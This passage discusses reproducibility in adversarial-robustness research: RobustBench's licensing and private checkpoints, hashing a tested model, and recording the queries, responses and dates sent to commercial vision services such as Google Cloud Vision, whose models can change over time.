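Models can have restrictions too. RobustBench releases networks under the permissive MIT licence unless their developers ask for another, and it accepts checkpoints that only the organisers may see. Publishing a hash of a private checkpoint would let the organisers show later that it was the file they tested, but outsiders still couldn't repeat the result.

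Researchers can't provide a hash of the model behind a commercial service. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) tested 23 transfer attacks against 11 defences and included Google Cloud Vision, whose owner can change the model at any time. Researchers can instead publish the images they sent, the complete responses and the date. If another team sends the same files a year later and gets different labels, those labels describe the service on the later date, and the original result may still have been correct.
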